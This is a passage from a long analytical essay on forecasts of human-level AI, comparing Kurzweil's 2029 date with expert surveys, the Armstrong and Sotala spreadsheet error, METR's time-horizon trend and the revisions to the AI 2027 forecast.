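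The predictions Brooks got right and the ones Kurzweil got wrong are largely about the same technologies. Robots, cars and rockets have to work in a messy physical world, where Brooks expected slow progress and Kurzweil expected fast progress.

### Bets against fast AI

Sceptics did worst when they predicted what AI software would be unable to do. Caplan had won his 23 bets by assuming that big changes are rare. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to "mass hysteria". After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm in early 2023, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029.

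Three months later Caplan reported, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected that his own blog post had leaked the answers, but knowledgeable friends told him that the model had no new training data. One exam doesn't settle a bet about six, but this result shows the problem with using a base rate for "new techs" in general, which doesn't account for how fast this particular technology was improving.

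Barnett had himself bet on slow progress. He and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen before 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* names some of the events, including a score above 80 percent on every subject of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

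The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus did better over a shorter period. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, though this is again a forecaster's own score. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Huang and Brockman publicly disagreed within the year, but neither defined AGI, and whether they have refuted his prediction depends on the definition.

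Industry leaders who named very early dates have a poor record too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and found one correct: that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because it covers only five forecasts and the site looks for the "loudest" ones.

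In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a writer on the losing side of the bet on slow progress, apparently Barnett, admits that "my AI timelines were simply too long". He says he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that if he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was going to lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

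## Whether expert opinion gives better dates

Luck may explain much of one forecaster's record, so Bostrom and other moderates preferred the combined opinion of many experts. That opinion improves on Kurzweil's dates only if experts know something about the timing of AI that other people don't. In 2012 two researchers from the movement's institutes looked for signs of such knowledge. They found none, but this was partly because they had misread a spreadsheet.

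### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two Singularity Institute researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50 percent chance if the forecaster had given one, and the middle answer if several experts had contributed. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence or a weaker kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

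Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained. Someone who predicts human-level AI has to judge a machine that has never existed and an event that will happen only once, and may retire before learning whether the prediction was right.

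Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" (known work) from "insight" (new discoveries). People can estimate fairly well how long known work will take. Even video game release dates, though often too optimistic, are rarely absurd. But nobody can schedule a discovery, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. Forecasters who expect AI once computers match the brain's speed treat the whole problem as grind, so they must show that it needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. They used Bostrom's 1998 essay as their example of the hardware comparison, which is a little unfair because Bostrom also discussed software. They listed Kurzweil's 1999 book among the works that used better methods, such as breaking the problem into parts or making interim predictions that can be checked.

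The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) they labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no indication that experts added anything to forecasts of when AI will arrive.

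This comparison would have been weak even with correct labels. With groups of 62 and 33, the margin of error on the difference between the two percentages is about 20 points, so a considerable difference between experts and non-experts could have gone undetected. The failed predictions are even weaker evidence, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2050 had not yet been proved wrong, so a list of failures leaves out the long forecasts of the same period.

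Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated the law in 2007 and named it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 placed AI within five years of the expected death. If the 55 dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have fallen in that range. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also concludes that the law probably has little effect on AI forecasts. Neither finding explains why any one person, such as Kurzweil, chose a particular date.

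### The misread column

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, used the same data for other work and noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, but not who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column for method had eight possible entries, among them "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for 33, which matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have read the column as a list of experts. Both agreed that their finding came from an error.

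"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without explaining it or that a non-expert relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons therefore counted as non-experts. Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups because they gave reasons only some of the time. Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. The study roughly compared predictions given with reasons to those given without. The two groups could easily look alike, since Kurzweil's date hardly changes whether or not he mentions hardware.

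Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the analysis. Armstrong contributed a new comparison based on the kind of person who made each prediction.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers try to build a generally intelligent machine, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems. The AGI researchers' predictions resembled the futurists', and AI researchers were only half as likely as AGI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. Predictions therefore seem to depend on the kind of expertise, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show that AI researchers forecast better, since AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they already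 expected AGI soon.

The 2012 study's claim that experts predict no differently from anyone else does not hold once the misread column is corrected. Much of the rest does not depend on that column, including the disagreement between forecasters, the theoretical reasons for expecting poor judgement and the test of the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

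A copy of the paper on Open Philanthropy's website still has the uncorrected claim in its abstract. A later journal article by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which Armstrong announced in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calls expert judgement about AI timelines poor, but its abstract does not repeat the comparison with non-experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also avoids the error, because it cites that article only for the low accuracy of AI predictions and adds that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, and neither point relies on the misread column.

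### Who answers a survey

Published predictions are a biased sample of opinion, because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to announce it than someone who doesn't expect it for a century. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that this bias makes the dates in public statements less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. It thought that choosing an optimistic group of people had a larger effect, of around two decades. Surveys avoid the bias towards announcements, but their results still depend on who is asked.

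In the earliest known poll, in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person expected it within ten years, 17 more within twenty and 19 more within fifty, which means that a majority expected human-level AI by 2022, seven years before Kurzweil's date.

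In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years of AI research, and the organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen. Only nine expected it by 2031. Kurzweil had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before, and few of these researchers agreed with his date.

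People at conferences about AGI gave much earlier dates. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 participants at AGI-09 about three milestones. The median years for a 50 percent chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference about human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median was 2050, although many of them had also attended AGI-09.

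Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided words such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have annoyed some respondents, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next thirty years.

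| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

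The overall median of 2040, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, was also the median of the AGI group, by far the largest of the four groups. The other three had medians of 2048 or 2050. The median for a 90 percent chance, 2075, is also too early as a summary of everyone's opinion, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who ticked "never" for that question.

Some people didn't answer because they objected to the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research for decades, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether they would give later dates. Three answered. The one from the philosophy conference chose a year 55 years after that group's median, while the two from the group of most-cited authors chose years averaging 25 years before their group's median. Three answers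 are too few to show whether non-respondents would give later dates, especially since the 25 who still didn't answer are the most likely to share Dreyfus's view.

Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys carried Singularitarian assumptions into Bostrom's forecast. They point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to run. People who take AGI seriously are also more likely to answer questions about it.

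The groups that Müller and Bostrom had not assembled themselves provide a partial test of this charge. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors both gave 2050, so the choice of respondents brought the headline date forward by about ten years. Still, surveying only the most-cited authors would have produced a mid-century date. These authors did not share all of the movement's hopes. None of them chose whole brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned brain, as one of the most promising routes to machine intelligence, although 46 percent of the AGI group did. They also thought a rapid rise to superintelligence less likely.

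### Larger samples

A better test came from AI Impacts, which in 2016 began surveying researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, without first asking whether they were interested in AGI. It asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first survey put a 50 percent chance at 2061, and a second in 2022, with 738 respondents, put it at 2060. These dates were about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's, which is how much difference AI Impacts had expected an optimistic sample to make. But part of the difference must come from the question, since "every task" is a much harder test than "most professions".

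In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals to take a survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 2,778 took part, which made it the largest survey of its kind. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was thirteen years earlier than in the previous round.

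About 15 percent of those contacted responded, so people with strong opinions about AI could still have distorted the results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace and the other organisers tried to prevent this by calling the subject "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, without mentioning extinction or other risks. They also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

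The researchers also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, but they made up a tenth of the total, which limits the effect. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the date slightly earlier.

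Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was still 5 percent. This is good evidence that the movement's members do not account for the risk estimates. It is weaker evidence about dates, because AI Impacts describes this check only for risk.

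Fisher and Severini's charge therefore explains some of the surveys better than others. Enthusiasts made up a large part of the samples behind the 2040 date, and they brought it forward. Their presence doesn't explain why mainstream AI authors expected machines to outperform people around 2060, and later around 2047. The whole field may have absorbed the idea of exponential progress, and no sample of AI researchers could rule that out. But the answers at Dartmouth in 2006 suggest that the idea was far from universal, and researchers' forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had given them a more obvious reason to change their minds.

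### How wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50 percent date for this "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

This gap may exist because people imagine different work when asked about "tasks" and "occupations". The first word may bring to mind writing code or recognising images, and the second surgeons and plumbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, instead attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is less likely, because the question asked when occupations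 would become automatable and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Whatever the cause, the researchers surveyed did not have one settled belief about when machines would surpass people.

Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others for the probability that the event would happen within particular numbers of years. Someone with a clear forecast should give matching answers to both versions. AI Impacts found in its early rounds that the choice changed the results, so it has kept both versions and combined them. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years for a single definition, about as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023.

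The forecast date also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent supplies only three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's points and then combine the curves into one forecast. They can do either step in several ways. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AI by 2040 at 90, 40 and 35 percent. The mean is 55 percent and the median is 40 percent, so the 50 percent date falls before 2040 if analysts use the mean and after 2040 if they use the median, and a newspaper could accurately report either date as what experts believe.

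Framing affects comparisons between rounds much less, because nearly all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The forecast for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, which may have contributed to the change. Still, both dates moved so far that a real change of opinion is the best explanation.

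The earlier date of 2060 can't have deserved much confidence if one year of news could bring it forward by thirteen years, even though 2023 was an eventful year and researchers should change their forecasts when they learn something important. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the policymakers' own.

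### The same people, asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a different kind of survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same computer scientists, economists, technologists and policy researchers every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, which helps separate knowledge of AI from skill at forecasting.

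The latest forecasts of AGI come from the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. (The ninth wave, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms.) The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
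- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100. Panellists first estimated the probability of that, with a median of 80 percent in both groups. The expert median therefore implies only about a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent. The experts put 50 percent at 2050 and 75 percent at 2065, so they would reach 62.5 percent in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from two questions, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their forecast.

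The panellists were also predicting each other's opinions. They were asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, so the forecast could be resolved without an official test. A panellist could believe that AGI will arrive in 2040 but that colleagues will take five years to admit it. A similar question caused confusion in 2025, when the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. It reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose that description isn't giving it a 23 percent chance of being right. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

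The panel's main advantage is that the institute can compare the same people's answers across waves, so a change in who responds can't explain a change in the results. It did this for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over those nine months of rapid progress in AI, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

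### How the experts have done so far

None of the dates for human-level AI can be checked yet, but experts have also predicted nearer milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

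The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' fourth survey, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents and asked when AI would solve a major open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The panel's forecasts for software were also too low. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

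Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies forecast best, because they were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. This rule doesn't cover their boldest claims, such as their failed predictions about AI smarter than any human or about agents joining the workforce in 2025. Todd also chose the comparisons himself, and most concern test scores and company revenue, where AI has advanced quickly. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

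These results make it more likely that the experts' later dates are also too late, though they don't prove it. Researchers could underestimate how soon AI will solve hard mathematical problems and still be right that general competence across all professions will take decades. But anyone using the surveys to correct Kurzweil should consider that the same kind of experts have recently underestimated AI progress.

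### The distance from 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has stayed the same throughout, so it can serve as a fixed point for comparing the surveys.

| Asked in | Respondents | What machines had to do | 50% chance by | Years after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 at an AGI conference | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 11 |
| 2011 | 35 at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Reach human-level intelligence | 2050 | 21 |
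| 2012–13 | 170 in Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 11 |
| 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 32 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same conferences | The same | 2060 | 31 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six conferences and journals | The same | 2047 | 18 |
| 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Outperform leading professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 21 |

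The table as a whole does not show a single trend, because both the respondents and the event change from row to row. The apparent move away from Kurzweil between 2013 and 2016 mostly reflects a less enthusiastic sample and a harder question. The apparent move away since 2023 may have a similar cause, since the panel includes economists and policy researchers and uses a demanding definition. Only the three AI Impacts rows have the same question and similar respondents. Their estimates hardly changed over six years, then moved more than a third of the way to 2029 in one year.

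80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. AGI before 2030 is now within the range of expert opinion, according to the review, though many experts disagree. It finds none of the groups especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, closer to Kurzweil's date than the estimates from large surveys.

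Most experts at first corrected Kurzweil by giving much later dates and saying how unsure they were. When they changed their minds, however, they moved towards his date, which he had not pushed back. This supports his forecast more than his reasons, because the researchers who answered in 2023 had seen a year of striking new AI systems, and the survey doesn't show that they had come to accept the law of accelerating returns. Most experts are still far from agreeing with him. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20 percent overall, and 2039 is ten years after Kurzweil expects it.

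## Whether measured AI progress supports early dates

Kurzweil and his early critics argued about chip prices because nobody could measure how far AI was from human ability. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had a graph of progress toward the threshold that mattered. Since March 2025, forecasters have had a graph of something close to that progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own. Much of the dispute over timelines is now about how to interpret the graph.

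### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the graph and updates it as companies release new models. Its main quantity is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate:

1. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a large set, most of it software work.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
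3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half.

If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, told readers of LessWrong. Those two figures make *k* about 0.8. Taken literally, the same curve puts the 99 percent horizon at half a minute. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably do whatever a person does in two hours. It also doesn't describe how long the model works, since the hours are the human's.

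The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. (Those two end points alone imply a slightly slower rate, since 4.8 doublings in twenty months is one every 4.2 months.)

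Extending the trend from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours requires 2.6 more doublings (log₂(167/27)). That would take a little over nine months at the current rate, or eighteen months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Task length for a person | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
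| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Even at the slower rate, AI would be able to complete half of month-long software tasks before Kurzweil's date of 2029. Reaching higher reliability would take longer. If the success rate of today's best models falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's did, their 80 percent horizon is about five hours. At the faster rate, that horizon would reach a working month in mid-2028.

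Sarma and colleagues wrote in a review for RAND in early 2026 that the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision once AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If the current trend continues, the 50 percent horizon will reach two working weeks around May 2027, so a test of those assumptions may come soon.

### How accurate the curve is

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, found in early 2026 that it had become hard to tell where AI was on the curve. In January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. But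 METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, although it comes from different tasks.

The interval was so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, the results give little information about how much longer a task it could complete. METR (2026) added in a March note on modelling assumptions that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less.

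The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. METR averages the successful attempts and treats the result as exact, though some tasks have few attempts and others have no successful ones. None of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would shift a date by a little over four months. Kurzweil defended his brain estimates in the same way, but the argument is stronger here because the rate comes from tests of AI itself.

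One possible bias could change the rate as well. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, its recorded times for long tasks are shorter than typical experts would need. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal steps on the graph are equally hard for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it matters less for growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed this easier range by then.

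None of these checks can establish that the trend will continue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. Those subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Companies have recently used much more computing power for this method. If that increase explains part of the faster pace, progress could slow once they have little computing power left to shift to it. Until then, an S-curve, which eventually levels off, would look like an exponential.

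### Work that a computer can't check

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the graph widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion holds only if progress in software carries over to work where success is harder to judge. METR's November update included some such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, where METR rated the latest ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but nobody has measured a doubling time for judgement.

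AI companies have begun to publish data about real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026), a TechRadar report, gives more modest figures from November. OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. The two announcements are compatible because the September goal concerned well-defined tasks, but the November figures imply a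 50 percent horizon of around three hours for everyday research, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converted models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

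A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work grew as fast as METR's, they would trail by about eighteen months. That would delay an early date without making it distant. Naam's evidence on growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the delay may be getting longer. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it is, but they are the most direct evidence available of how fast AI is improving at the job itself.

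Naam also responds to the objections that the index might be a poor guide to time horizons, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The last objection matters a great deal at 80 percent success. If a fifth of the experiments researchers give an agent would fail however well anyone ran them, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80 percent, and its measured horizon would be a poor measure of its ability. Impossible tasks affect the comparison at 50 percent less, and there the gap is about ninefold, or a little over three doublings.

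### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor debated with its authors, is the best-known dated forecast to use time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then becomes superintelligent. The forecast behind it extrapolated the growth of the coding horizon to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers, then estimated how much such AI would speed up the remaining research.

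The dates depended on a "superexponential" version of the curve, in which the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Yudkowsky's half-serious story of AIs that double their own speed had the same mathematical form.

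The end date of such a curve depends more on how fast the forecaster assumes the doubling time shrinks than on the measured horizon. Starting from one hour, the curve reaches a working year in 27 months. If the real starting point were one minute, sixty times lower, it would still get there in 33 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, the same error would delay the date by about two years. A few years of noisy data can't establish how fast the doubling time shrinks. There is a reasonable argument for some shrinkage, since a model that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one, but it doesn't establish the rate either.

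In tdo's discussion thread, one commenter pointed out that the curve reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that month, but the best score so far was about 75 percent. By January 2026 the best measured 50 percent horizon was about five hours, so the 80 percent horizon was almost certainly still well below four hours.

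Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project now uses more exact milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which passes a similar test against a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
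|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research | 2027, in the scenario |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

New measurements explain only part of the April change. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new METR data (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also lowered the 80 percent horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

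In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted much of the case against their method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The paper adds two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and extrapolates how far it exceeds 1. For example, if uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, the excess has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and another doubling would bring uplift to 3. Uplift is more directly relevant to the forecast than a time horizon is, but measuring it depends on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

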